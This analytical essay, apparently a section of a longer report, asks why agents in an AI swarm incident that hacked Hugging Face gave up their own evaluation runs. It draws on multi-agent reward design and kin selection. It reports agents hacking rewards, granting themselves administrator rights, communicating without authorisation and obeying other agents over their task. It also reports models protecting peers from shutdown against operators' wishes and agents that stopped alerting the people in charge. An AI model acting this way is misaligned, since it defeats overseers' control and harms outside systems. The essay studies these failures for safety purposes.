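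Accepting removal on a ballot is also easier than ending one's own run. A single vote out of five often doesn't decide the result, and the fixed ballots were separate from the live games and had no consequences. Still, Rehm's results are relevant to the July recruiters, whose messages invoked the team and the hundreds of agents who might benefit. If one sentence about duty can raise acceptance from a third to nine-tenths, such messages may have contributed heavily to the sacrifices, whatever the agents preferred before reading them.

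### Regard for other models

Models sometimes protect one another even without an appeal from the group. Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models for *Peer-preservation in frontier models* (2026). All eight acted to keep another model from being shut down, against their operators' intentions, as Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo note in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Rehm points out that the models gave up nothing material by doing so. The results therefore don't show how much a model would sacrifice for a peer, though they do suggest some preference about what happens to it.

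Cassel and colleagues did include some choices that required a sacrifice. They measured "welfare regard", a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They placed five models in seven settings with another AI agent. Claude Opus 4.8 acted in line with welfare regard 38% of the time on average, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 did so 27–32% of the time.

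These averages combine help that requires a real sacrifice with kind words. In one setting, a model manages another agent that receives hostile comments on its work, and can comfort it while giving up almost nothing. In another, a model has just enough computing capacity to finish its own jobs before a deadline, and a newcomer can't run anything unless the model gives up some of its place in the queue. Grok was the most willing to give up its place but almost never offered comfort. The queue setting is more informative for predicting self-sacrifice.

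Cassel and colleagues made Claude choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. Claude kept working if the peer expressed little or moderate distress, and nearly always helped if the peer expressed high distress. When Claude monitored conversations between agents, it always stepped in to stop hostile language if this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. In the second case, Claude was weighing the benefit of stepping in against leaving other conversations unreviewed, rather than against a loss to its own score.

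Claude's generosity also depended on how the researchers labelled the model it was helping, while changing the actual model had no clear effect. In a setting where agents compete for resources, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Averaged across settings, Claude and Gemini both favoured their own model families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

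A utility function can represent a preference for some peers over others by giving each peer's payoff its own weight. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on the same model, so a preference for agents running the same model could have made sacrifice more likely. But neither model involved was among the five that Cassel and colleagues tested, and Grok's behaviour shows that not all models have this preference.

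Claude's explanations didn't reveal the effect of the label. It usually said it was maximising efficiency when it gave resources to a peer labelled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when it kept them from a peer with another label. The July agents' stated reasons could also fail to show what influenced their behaviour.

Cassel and colleagues warn that behaviour consistent with concern may have other causes. A model might share resources because this serves a larger goal, or comfort a peer because it has learned to respond to distress that way. It might assume that all the agents are working for the same user, or extend to other models the helpfulness it learned for people. They also caution that the July agents may have identified with the whole group, in which case their sacrifices weren't directed at others.

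## Training on shared rewards, and the comparison with kin selection

If the July agents identified with the whole group, they may have learned this in training. An agent rewarded for its team's total can raise its training reward by giving up its own score, as in the earlier example of three teammates.

### How a pooled reward strengthens sacrifice

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. The developer combines their results into a shared reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust all of them. Agents that run on the same language model share one set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so what each agent does in training can change how all of them behave later.

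A common method is to have the team attempt a task several times, then make the agents more likely to repeat what they did in better-than-average attempts and less likely to repeat what they did in worse ones.

Suppose a developer trains the 101 agents of the worked game on their total number of passes. When one agent ends its run, the total changes by nd − p, so on average training strengthens the sacrifice whenever nd is greater than p. The total rises by 0.98 if the agent at p = 0.02 ends its run and by 0.4 if the agent at p = 0.6 does, so training strengthens both sacrifices. If the developer rewarded each agent only for its own pass, ending its run would lower an agent's reward by p, and training would weaken the sacrifice at any p above zero, however much the peers gained.

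A pooled reward can also teach similar agents to take different roles. Suppose 101 agents each start with a 0.6 chance of passing, and each one that ends its run adds 0.01 to the chance of every agent still running. The expected number of passes is 60.6 if no agent ends its run and 64.8 if 20 do, since the remaining 81 then have a 0.8 chance each. Beyond about 20, further sacrifices lower the total, because each agent that ends its run gives up a higher chance of passing and has fewer peers left to help. Training would make these extra sacrifices less likely, provided that agents could tell how many others had already ended their runs.

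### Team spirit

Developers can also mix individual and group rewards. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, had a setting called "team spirit" that ran from 0 to 1. If τ stands for team spirit, each agent's reward was

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward.

In the worked game, an agent that ends its run lowers its own result by p and raises the average of all n + 1 agents by (nd − p)/(n + 1). Its sacrifice begins to pay when

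τ × (nd − p)/(n + 1) > (1 − τ) × p.

For the agent at p = 0.02, team spirit has to be above about 0.67. For the agent at 0.6, it has to be above 0.993. The table shows how ending the run changes the agent's expected training reward:

| Training reward | Agent at p = 0.02 | Agent at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Own result only (τ = 0) | −0.02 | −0.6 |
| Team spirit of 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.30 |
| Team spirit of 0.9 | +0.007 | −0.06 |
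| Team average only (τ = 1) | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Team total | +0.98 | +0.4 |

The thresholds are high because averaging divides the benefit by 101, while the agent bears its own loss in full. In a team of five whose other members gain one pass in total, the thresholds fall to about 0.09 and 0.88. If the developer mixed in the team's total instead of its average, the threshold would be p/(nd), which equals the break-even weight. Two developers who both say they reward teamwork could therefore train agents that behave very differently.

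Researchers used shared rewards long before language-model agents. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek, giving the hiders +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues instead changed each agent's individual reward, adding penalties for inequality similar to the ones Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. They found that this could help groups cooperate over shared resources. But these penalties would discourage the sacrifice in the worked game, just as inequity aversion did.

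### Who deserves the credit

A shared reward measures how well the team did, without showing which agent was responsible. Working this out is known as the credit assignment problem.

The problem is serious in large groups. If each of 100 peers has an independent 0.3 chance of passing, the total typically varies by four or five passes from one attempt to the next by chance. The struggling agent's sacrifice adds 0.98 passes on average. It would take about 175 attempts with the sacrifice and 175 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. For the agent at 0.6, it would take more than 1,000 of each. A sacrifice that raises the total on average may therefore be hard to learn.

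Free-riding can arise in the same way. If a team succeeds while one member does nothing, training strengthens the idleness along with the useful work. The idle agent might have earned a higher reward by working, so it hasn't necessarily exploited anyone. Free-riding can earn an agent more reward when it alone is penalised for its effort. Suppose an agent in a team of ten can add 0.2 passes to the total, and the developer rewards the team average but deducts 0.05 from the agent's reward for the extra computing time. Working then raises the agent's share by 0.02, which leaves it 0.03 worse off after the deduction.

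One remedy is to estimate what the team would have achieved if an agent had acted differently, and to reward that agent for the difference. A perfect estimate would credit the sacrificing agent in the worked game with exactly nd − p, without noise from the other agents' luck.

Malenfant and Richards found, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that these remedies can fail even when an agent loses nothing by helping. In their simple game, two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents get a further 1 if both doors are open. The first agent to use the key should therefore drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it and can't tell whether its partner has left the key for it, so Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift.

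They tested nine learning algorithms, several of them designed for credit assignment. After training, agents using any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some algorithms still learned to open individual doors, but others mostly stopped opening any. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When agents could also see their own last action, one of the simplest algorithms learned to share the key, though unreliably. A correction that accounted for how the partner's behaviour affects the collective reward made that algorithm more consistent.

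This makes it less likely that a pooled reward would teach self-sacrifice from scratch. But the agents in the key game were small networks with no prior knowledge. A language model has been trained on text about teamwork and sacrifice, so it may try them without first discovering them by chance. Agents that share a message board can also announce what they have done, which makes the gift visible and makes it easier to assign credit for the reward.

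### Hamilton's rule

Evolution poses a similar puzzle, since natural selection should remove traits that reduce the number of offspring an animal has. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton showed that such traits can spread if they help relatives, a process called kin selection.

Suppose a gene makes an animal give up c offspring so that a relative can have b more. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the relative is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is one half for full siblings. The act costs the gene c through the helper's lost offspring and gains it r × b through the relative's extra ones. The gene therefore spreads if

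r × b > c.

A gene for giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more will spread, because half of three is greater than one. It won't spread if the sibling has only 1.5 more.

In the worked game, the cost is p and the benefit is nd, so Hamilton's rule requires r to be greater than p/(nd). This threshold is the same as the break-even weight, but here the animal doesn't have to value others' success or know anything about genes or relatives, as long as its behaviour has the right effects.

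Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built a version of relatedness into training rewards. They gave each agent a genotype, a string of numbers, and measured the similarity of two agents, h, as the share of positions where their strings matched. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the other's payoff. For agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110, h is 0.75, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent facing a cooperator gets 5.25 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets 3.75 for cooperating and 1.75 for defecting.

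In one experiment, 64 agents with different genotypes played prisoner's dilemmas against one another. They could recognise each opponent but couldn't see its genotype. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When each agent's reward was only its own payoff, all of them defected. In another experiment, agents had to treat all opponents alike, and they cooperated more when most of their opponents came from their own community.

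The match with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, because Rosseau and colleagues built similarity into the reward. Their results show that simple learners can respond correctly to such a reward, but not that similar agents will help one another when the reward does not depend on similarity. Their measure of similarity, h, also differs from biological relatedness. Two random binary strings match at half their positions on average, so strangers have an h of about 0.5, whereas in biology a random member of the population has a relatedness of zero.

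### Are copies of a model relatives?

Copies of one model have identical weights, so one might set their relatedness at 1. Hamilton's rule would then favour sacrifice whenever nd is greater than p, which is also the condition for a pooled reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) encourage the comparison in *Avalon-M1* by likening the weights shared by a team of agents to a gene pool.

But kin selection requires genetic variation. If every member of a population already carries a gene for sacrifice, as in a population of identical copies, helping one member rather than another doesn't make the gene more common, because there is no other version of the gene to replace.

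The bigger difference is that reinforcement learning strengthens what a successful agent did, rather than every tendency in its weights. Suppose an agent ends its run, its 100 identical peers gain one pass in total as a result, and the developer rewards each agent separately. The algorithm weakens the tendency to sacrifice, because the agent that acted on it scored zero. It strengthens what the successful peers did, such as reading the board and using what they found. The peers' weights also contain the tendency to sacrifice, but their success doesn't strengthen it, since they didn't act on it.

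In kin selection, by contrast, a surviving relative passes on the gene for sacrifice even if it never sacrifices anything itself. A gradient update, the small change that training makes to the weights after a batch of attempts, strengthens behaviour that occurred in well-rewarded attempts rather than selecting between genomes by how many offspring they leave.

The developer's reward scheme therefore determines how much AI agents act for each other's benefit, as relatedness (r) does in evolution. Identical copies with separate rewards behave as if r were 0, because the helper isn't rewarded in training for what its peers gain. Two agents that both receive the team's total reward behave as if r were 1, even if they are built on entirely different models.

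Something closer to natural selection happens when a developer trains several candidate models and keeps the one whose agents do best as a group. A tendency to sacrifice could then make the developer more likely to keep a model, even if no individual agent had been rewarded for it. But there are far fewer such choices than gradient updates, and many other traits affect which model the developer keeps.

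### Did shared rewards cause the July sacrifices?

One explanation of the July incident is that OpenAI trained the main model in teams with a pooled reward. The agents would have learned that giving up one run could raise the group's result, and then acted the same way in ExploitGym, although their scores were not pooled there. They might have come to care whether their peers passed, or just developed a habit of working for any group they found.

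Several features of the incident fit this account. Agents often expressed delight at finding other agents, and Wijk and colleagues quote one that reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE[big] set out to delegate work rather than do it all itself, as the leader of a trained team might. Cotra said in an interview that some agents helped the group after solving their own tasks legitimately. KAM1196A's conclusion, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", resembles a comparison of nd with p.

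KAM1196A's hesitation fits this explanation less well. An agent that had fully adopted the group's total as its utility would value a peer's pass as much as its own. If such an agent believed that its sacrifice would save hundreds of runs, it should have agreed immediately, even with an excellent chance of passing. KAM1196A stalled for two hours, so either it doubted what it had been told or it valued its peers' passes much less than its own.

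OpenAI's own explanation provides some support. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which lets a model launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. In the earliest example in OpenAI's timeline, from May 12, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as generalisation from training with the tool, and says later training reinforced it. Over one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

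This is evidence that the effects of multi-agent training can spread to agents that are supposed to work alone. But the behaviour is communication, which can be in an agent's own interest. OpenAI illustrates it with an invented message in which an agent offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Two agents that traded answers could both score higher, so training could strengthen the exchange even if it rewarded each agent separately. An agent that ends its own run to inform the others gets no such benefit.

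### The contrast with Claude

Anthropic's agents behaved quite differently in experiments from the same summer, which might suggest that cooperation like that of the July agents requires special training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, initially unaware of one another, were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited job queue made 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

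Some of the other results look much more cooperative. Agents selling the same product agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of their programming conflicts in a truce, while most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In several Mythos 5 conflicts, the agents ran a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up the task their user had assigned. Giving up the task is fairly close to self-sacrifice, though the losers may have decided they couldn't win anyway.

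The settings also differed too much for a fair comparison. Anthropic had given the agents in the programming conflict incompatible goals, and each agent in the pricing game was maximising its own profit. The July agents all thought they had to get past the same scorer, and one agent's discovery could help them all. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had trained these Claude models in teams, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shared rewards.

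### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

OpenAI doesn't say how it divided rewards between agents in its multi-agent training, and a collaboration tool is compatible with many reward schemes. Zarov and colleagues describe several that other developers use. The makers of Kimi K2.5 train only the agent that assigns the work and leave its subagents' weights unchanged. Others estimate each agent's contribution. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers add a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward.

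These schemes would have different effects on sacrifice. Training only the leader could teach it to sacrifice its subagents in risky experiments, much as the July recruiters did, but wouldn't teach a subagent to volunteer for them. Rewarding each agent for its estimated contribution could strengthen voluntary sacrifice more efficiently than a pooled reward would. The effect of a collaboration bonus would depend on what the developer counted as collaboration.

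A pooled reward might not teach an agent to give up its own score if it never had one. A subagent that reports to a leader and submits no answer of its own can drop its work without failing any task. It might learn that it is expendable, or just that it should do what other agents tell it, which is a rival explanation of the July behaviour. To learn the trade-off in the worked game, agents would need results of their own that count towards a common total.

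A more basic objection to the hypothesis is that, if OpenAI rewarded each agent only for its own answer, sacrifice would not have earned a reward. Separate rewards can teach an agent to search for other agents, read their messages and trade information. They can also accidentally strengthen help given without return, if agents that happen to post useful messages also tend to pass. But an agent that ends its run before passing gets a low reward, so training should weaken that behaviour whenever the agent had some chance of passing. If it had no chance, training would neither weaken nor strengthen the behaviour. A habit of cooperation could still carry over to sacrifice.

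### What happened when researchers trained a team

Avalon-M1 comes closer to a direct test, because Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning disclosed how they rewarded it. They trained this language model, which has 120 billion weights, to run whole organisations of agents. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same weights and communicate through a message board, where any agent can also read any other's full transcript.

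Zarov and colleagues added up the rewards that all the agents in an organisation earned and compared the total with the totals from 16 attempts at the same task. They used the difference to strengthen or weaken everything the agents had written, without estimating each agent's contribution. They also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. Time limits gave the agents a reason to work in parallel. Training lasted 200 steps, each a round of attempts followed by an update. The 147 training environments included software projects, scientific problems and betting markets. About a fifth of the attempts used a single agent.

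Despite the credit assignment problem, the method raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. These offers are weak evidence of a willingness to sacrifice, because an agent rewarded for the team's total loses nothing by helping where its help is most useful.

Zarov and colleagues tested whether this cooperation carried over to situations outside training by having the model play several games at ten points between steps 50 and 200. In the public goods game, agents gave about half of their tokens at step 50, 81% at step 100, only 31% at step 150, and about half again by the end. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish one another, they contributed 94–97% throughout.

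Trust also declined in the stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between a safe prize (the hare) and a larger one (the stag) that players get only if enough of them choose it. Here, the threshold was six of the eight agents. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. As training went on, the agents talked more about the safety of the guaranteed prize and the risk that too few others would join the hunt, but not more about self-interest.

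In another game, agents could spend tokens on themselves, on their own team, on a pool for everyone or on harming a rival team. Spending on harm fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2%, then later rose to 10–12%. The agents spent most of the tokens this freed on themselves or their own team, and never put more than 1% into the pool for everyone.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Agents kept cooperating when they could enforce cooperation or benefit from it within the game, but cooperated less when it depended on trust. Later versions of the model contributed less to the public good, though they should have contributed more if a shared reward reliably created a general concern for others.

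### Who leaves the crew?

The test most relevant to July involved a crew of eight agents with too little air. Two had to leave so that the other six could survive, and leaving seemed to mean certain death. The agents could hold a lottery, but nothing forced the losers to go. Zarov and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times at each of the ten points in training.

| | Step 50 | Best later result | Step 200 |
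|---|---|---|---|
| Average survivors (at most six) | 5.23 | 5.60 | 5.10 |
| Unnecessary deaths per run | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Agents chosen by lottery that left | 61% | 77% | 68% |
| Runs in which too few left in time | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At every stage of training, some agents sacrificed themselves. For most of training, the agents also became better at limiting the sacrifice to the two agents required, which is what a reward for the group's total should encourage. In two runs at step 200, however, most of the agents chosen by lottery refused to leave, nobody took their place, and the air ran out on the seventh day.

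Dale, one of the agents chosen, offered on the first day to go "if the group thinks I should". By the seventh day it had decided to stay, because leaving meant almost certain death while help might still arrive. The air had run out by then, so leaving might no longer have saved anyone. But the earlier refusals show that an unenforced lottery can fail even among agents trained on a common reward, much as it did among self-interested agents in the worked game.

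Leaving doesn't require much concern for others in this scenario. If fewer than two agents leave, everyone dies, so an agent that expects nobody else to leave has almost nothing to lose by doing so. It has more reason to stay if it thinks someone else will leave. The July recruits who thought they were poisoned also had little to lose. A better test of a shared reward would offer agents a good chance of surviving on their own and a larger benefit to the group if they gave up that chance.

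Zarov and colleagues also can't say how much of this behaviour the shared reward caused. They had too little computing power to train a second copy of the model with a single agent on the same tasks. They also first tested the model after 50 steps of training, so it may already have been willing to sacrifice when training on collective rewards began. Their model is far weaker than OpenAI's and had much less training.

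They did recreate something close to the July incident, with other agents pressing the model to join a cyberattack on an outside company so that they could pass an evaluation. No agent trained on collective rewards attacked the company in any run. However, the share of runs in which at least one agent told the people in charge fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by the end. Shared rewards may therefore help explain why agents stay loyal to a group, but in this model they weren't enough to make agents do whatever the group wanted.

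## Hidden subgoals and misspecified objectives

An agent might end its run without caring about its peers or the group's total. Suppose training has taught it to carry out any instruction it finds, and another agent tells it to stop. Stopping is then what it wants to do, and looks like a sacrifice only to an observer who assumes that the agent mainly wanted to pass.

One way to describe such an agent is to add a second goal to its utility:

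U = x + v × z.

Here x is the agent's own expected score, z measures how far it achieves the other goal, and v is the weight it gives that goal. The agent ends its run if doing so raises v × z by more than p. If z is the number of peers that pass, the agent is an altruist. But z could also be the number of orders the agent obeys, or the amount of information it posts.

Suppose an agent values obeying an order at a tenth of a pass. If told to end its run, it does so at p = 0.02 but carries on at p = 0.6. In the worked game, an altruist that values each peer's pass at a tenth of its own makes the same two choices. Changing the benefit to the peers can change the altruist's choices but not the obedient agent's. If the peers stood to gain ten passes instead of one, the altruist would end its run even at p = 0.6. If they stood to gain nothing, it would carry on even at p = 0.02.

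### Three routes to an unexpected goal

A misspecified objective is a reward that omits or misstates what the developer wanted. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. A similar mistake could make agents appear generous. Suppose a developer wants agents to help one another when doing so takes little effort, and rewards them with 1 for a pass and 0.05 for each message they answer. An agent with a 0.6 chance of passing could instead use the rest of its budget to answer 20 messages, earning a certain reward of 1 without passing. Training would strengthen this behaviour even if the answers were useless.

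A proxy goal is one that an agent learns because it was correlated with reward in training, but that can later lead to different behaviour from the intended goal. Suppose every message an agent receives in training comes from a leader working on the same task. Following messages and advancing the task then earn the same reward, so the rewards don't favour one goal over the other. The two goals conflict when the agent meets strangers who have tasks of their own. The reward formula in this example is correct, so the developer would have to fix the problem by adding training cases in which the two goals lead to different choices.

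An instrumental subgoal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For example, an agent may need access to a file store to finish its task. Once it has finished, it no longer needs such access, and it would stop seeking more if it reconsidered its plans. But if training has rewarded seeking access on thousands of tasks, the agent may keep doing so out of habit. It might even risk having its run ended to open a file store that only other agents can use.

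### Evidence that learned goals can differ from intended ones

The classic demonstration of a proxy goal used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so a loss of skill didn't explain the error. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the error much less common.

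More recent work suggests that what a language model learns from a reward also depends on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded it for either. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

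The best evidence about the models in the July incident comes from OpenAI's training records. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. According to the OpenAI technical report, the agent gave itself administrator rights on its computer, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded that too. Such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model.

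These objectives are misspecified because the graders rewarded the result without penalising how the agent reached it. The records show a trend but include no comparison with a model that never received such rewards. In both examples the agent gained by breaking the rules, so neither example shows how an agent might learn to give up its own reward.

A model can keep pursuing a learned goal when there is no reward to win, as in the July evaluation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Cotra points out that a model that tried only when it believed it was in training would be useless to its developer, who would probably discard it. Developers therefore favour models whose goals carry over to new settings, and unwanted goals can carry over too.

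### Why reward hacking alone is not enough

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. It explains much of the July incident. The agents wanted a passing score, believed that an honest solution was impossible, and looked for ways to deceive the scorer. But an agent that cares only about its own result has no reason to end its run so that others can cheat successfully.

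Each reward hacker would want another agent to run the risky experiments, so if the agents were reward hacking, we would expect them to free-ride. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding on the board.

An agent might still try an untested cheat on its own submission in the hope of passing, but it would have no reason to add a program that reports the outcome to others.

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. An agent can do any of the first three to improve its own score, but adopting another agent's goal may require it to fail. A complete explanation must account for why an agent would take on such a goal. A shared reward is one possible reason, but there are several others.

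### Following instructions found in the environment

The agents may have learned to act on any instructions they came across, whoever wrote them. They could have learned this as subagents, which may see only the part of a task that a leader assigns them. Suppose a team earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time when its subagents follow their assignments and 40% of the time when they ignore them. If they also check whether each assignment makes sense for the whole task, the team succeeds 61% of the time, but the developer deducts 0.03 from the reward for the extra computing time. Following assignments without checking them then earns the highest average reward, 0.60 compared with 0.58 with checking.

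Similarly, a worker ant follows chemical trails that other ants have left without working out how this helps the colony. Some parasites exploit ants by imitating the colony's chemicals. An agent that responded to messages in this way could end its run on request without having learned to value the group's success.

This explanation assumes that OpenAI trained subagents as well as leaders, rewarded the subagents for the leader's success, and rarely gave them instructions they should have rejected. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its reward scheme, but it acknowledges that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. It is now building training environments to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and that one researcher mentioned the agents' training to collaborate as a possible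 reason.

Several recorded decisions look like obedience. KAM1196A thought it should obey the collective, the agent that accepted "permadeath" noted that it had explicit permission, and EARLY[big] agreed after others told it to go ahead. Orders also spread widely; in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others.

If agents simply followed orders, though, they should have obeyed orders to wait as readily as orders to go. Agents used commands such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to manage shared resources, and Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they mostly respected these commands. But one agent noticed many others breaking a hold, and another complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. A third agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as permission. That agent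 was less waiting for instructions than seeking approval for a plan it already wanted to carry out.

The first reporting programs are also hard to explain as obedience, because the agents that left them on July 9 were volunteers. Agent 49903 compared the risk with the likely gain when it withdrew from its own experiment. Cotra's impression is that agents would accept a loss if it helped the others a lot but not if it helped only a little, a distinction that an obedient agent has no reason to make.

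OpenAI had also instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that any other approach would fail. An explanation of the sacrifices as instruction-following must therefore include why the agents prioritised a stranger's message over the original task. They may have learned to prioritise the most recent or most specific instruction, or they may have stopped following the original one because they thought it was impossible. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from obedience alone.

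A developer's instructions can greatly affect how its models behave. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. Because OpenAI changed both together, the instructions may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI also measured break-ins rather than sacrifices, and nobody has reported whether the same change would make agents refuse a recruiter.

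### A habit of communicating

Communication may have become a habit because it raised each agent's own score in earlier training. Agents were using an improvised message board while the main model was in training. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that training reinforced using the board because talking to other agents and reaching the internet helped the model score higher. The OpenAI technical report also says that training reinforced improvised communication, but gives no figures for how much this communication raised scores.

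Agents can learn to help each other without a shared reward. Two agents that trade answers can both score higher, so rewarding each agent only for its own answer also reinforces the help it gives the other.

The habit could persist even when no reply is possible. Sending a last message just before submitting barely affects an agent's expected score, so training puts little pressure on the agent to stop. Even a reporting program with a 5% chance of spoiling the scoring lowers the expected score by only 0.001 if the agent's chance of passing is 0.02. That loss is far too small to stand out from the variation in rewards between runs. Deliberately ending a run that has a 0.6 chance of passing loses much more expected score, so training would weaken that behaviour, but only if agents tried it during training.

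A habit of this kind would explain why agents joined in so quickly. One decided, in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, that it needed "to urgently join the current team". PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. The reporting programs also fit this explanation well, because they let an agent keep sending messages to the board after its run had ended.

OpenAI's figures only partly support the idea that training was strengthening a general urge to communicate. If it had been, the overall rate of unauthorised communication should have risen, but only the more serious cases became more common. The agents may have acquired the habit of communicating earlier, perhaps from their training with the official collaboration tool, and later learned which kinds of message were most useful.

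The agents that shut down their own test programs are harder to explain. A habit of sharing discoveries could explain why an agent reports what it knows, but not why it would risk its run to find out more. KAM1196A also tried to delay its experiment by two hours, which doesn't look habitual. Another agent reasoned that it might be unfair to withhold a discovery from peers with their own tasks and deadlines, while noting that its task didn't tell it to help them. Its stated reason was fairness rather than the hope of an answer, though it may have been justifying something it would have done anyway.

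### Making the collective more capable

Agents might also have come to value the group's capabilities for their own sake. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks and began to seek access, information and credentials that might be useful to the collective. One agent noted that it had started with an ExploitGym task but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

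Training could have produced this goal. Agents often worked on tasks with missing tools or faulty software, so those that looked for other tools sometimes earned rewards that the rest missed. They could then have learned to seek access before knowing how they would use it. Once they shared a message board, anything one agent obtained was soon available to the others. Increasing the group's capabilities would then have correlated with increasing their own, and could have become a proxy goal.

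An agent with this goal might end its run to obtain information for the board even if it didn't care whether any peer passed, because it would value what the information added to the group's abilities. In the utility formula, z would be the group's knowledge and access, and the agent would end its run if the increase in z was worth more to it than p.

The reasoning of JAN183411, which became a leading coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, fits this description. It hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task, but added that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". Another agent thought generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often lacked a clear idea of how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something worth sharing. On July 13, agents obtained administrator credentials for the service that hosted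 the board, but the investigators don't know whether or how the agents used them.

An agent that only wants to pass can still have good reason to collect things with no immediate use. It might not know which access will matter, so it gathers as much as it can. Nearly all the agents whose motives the investigators classified wanted to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, so most of them still seem to have connected the attack with passing their tasks.

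PHASEONE[big]'s behaviour also suggests that it valued capabilities as a means to an end. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym test programs and assigned agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, even though the group was still gaining access. The evidence isn't conclusive, because PHASEONE[big]'s transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

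A goal of making the group more capable would sometimes count against sacrifice too. An agent with a large budget can keep working for the group, so the group loses a valuable worker if that agent ends its run. This fits the recruiters' preference for agents with little budget left. It fits less well with the pressure on EARLY[big], which had a very large budget, unless the agents thought that what they would learn about the scorer was worth more than all the work EARLY[big] could still do.

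To test whether access is a lasting goal for agents or a temporary means, researchers could tell them that all tasks had been scored and the results were final. Agents that wanted access only to help themselves or their peers pass should then stop looking for it. If agents kept taking risks to give the board new access, they would probably have come to value access in itself.

### Persuasion and human stories

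Other agents may simply have persuaded the recruits to act against their own interests. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to give way when someone insists. If this tendency extends to messages from other agents, a recruiter could persuade an agent by persisting.

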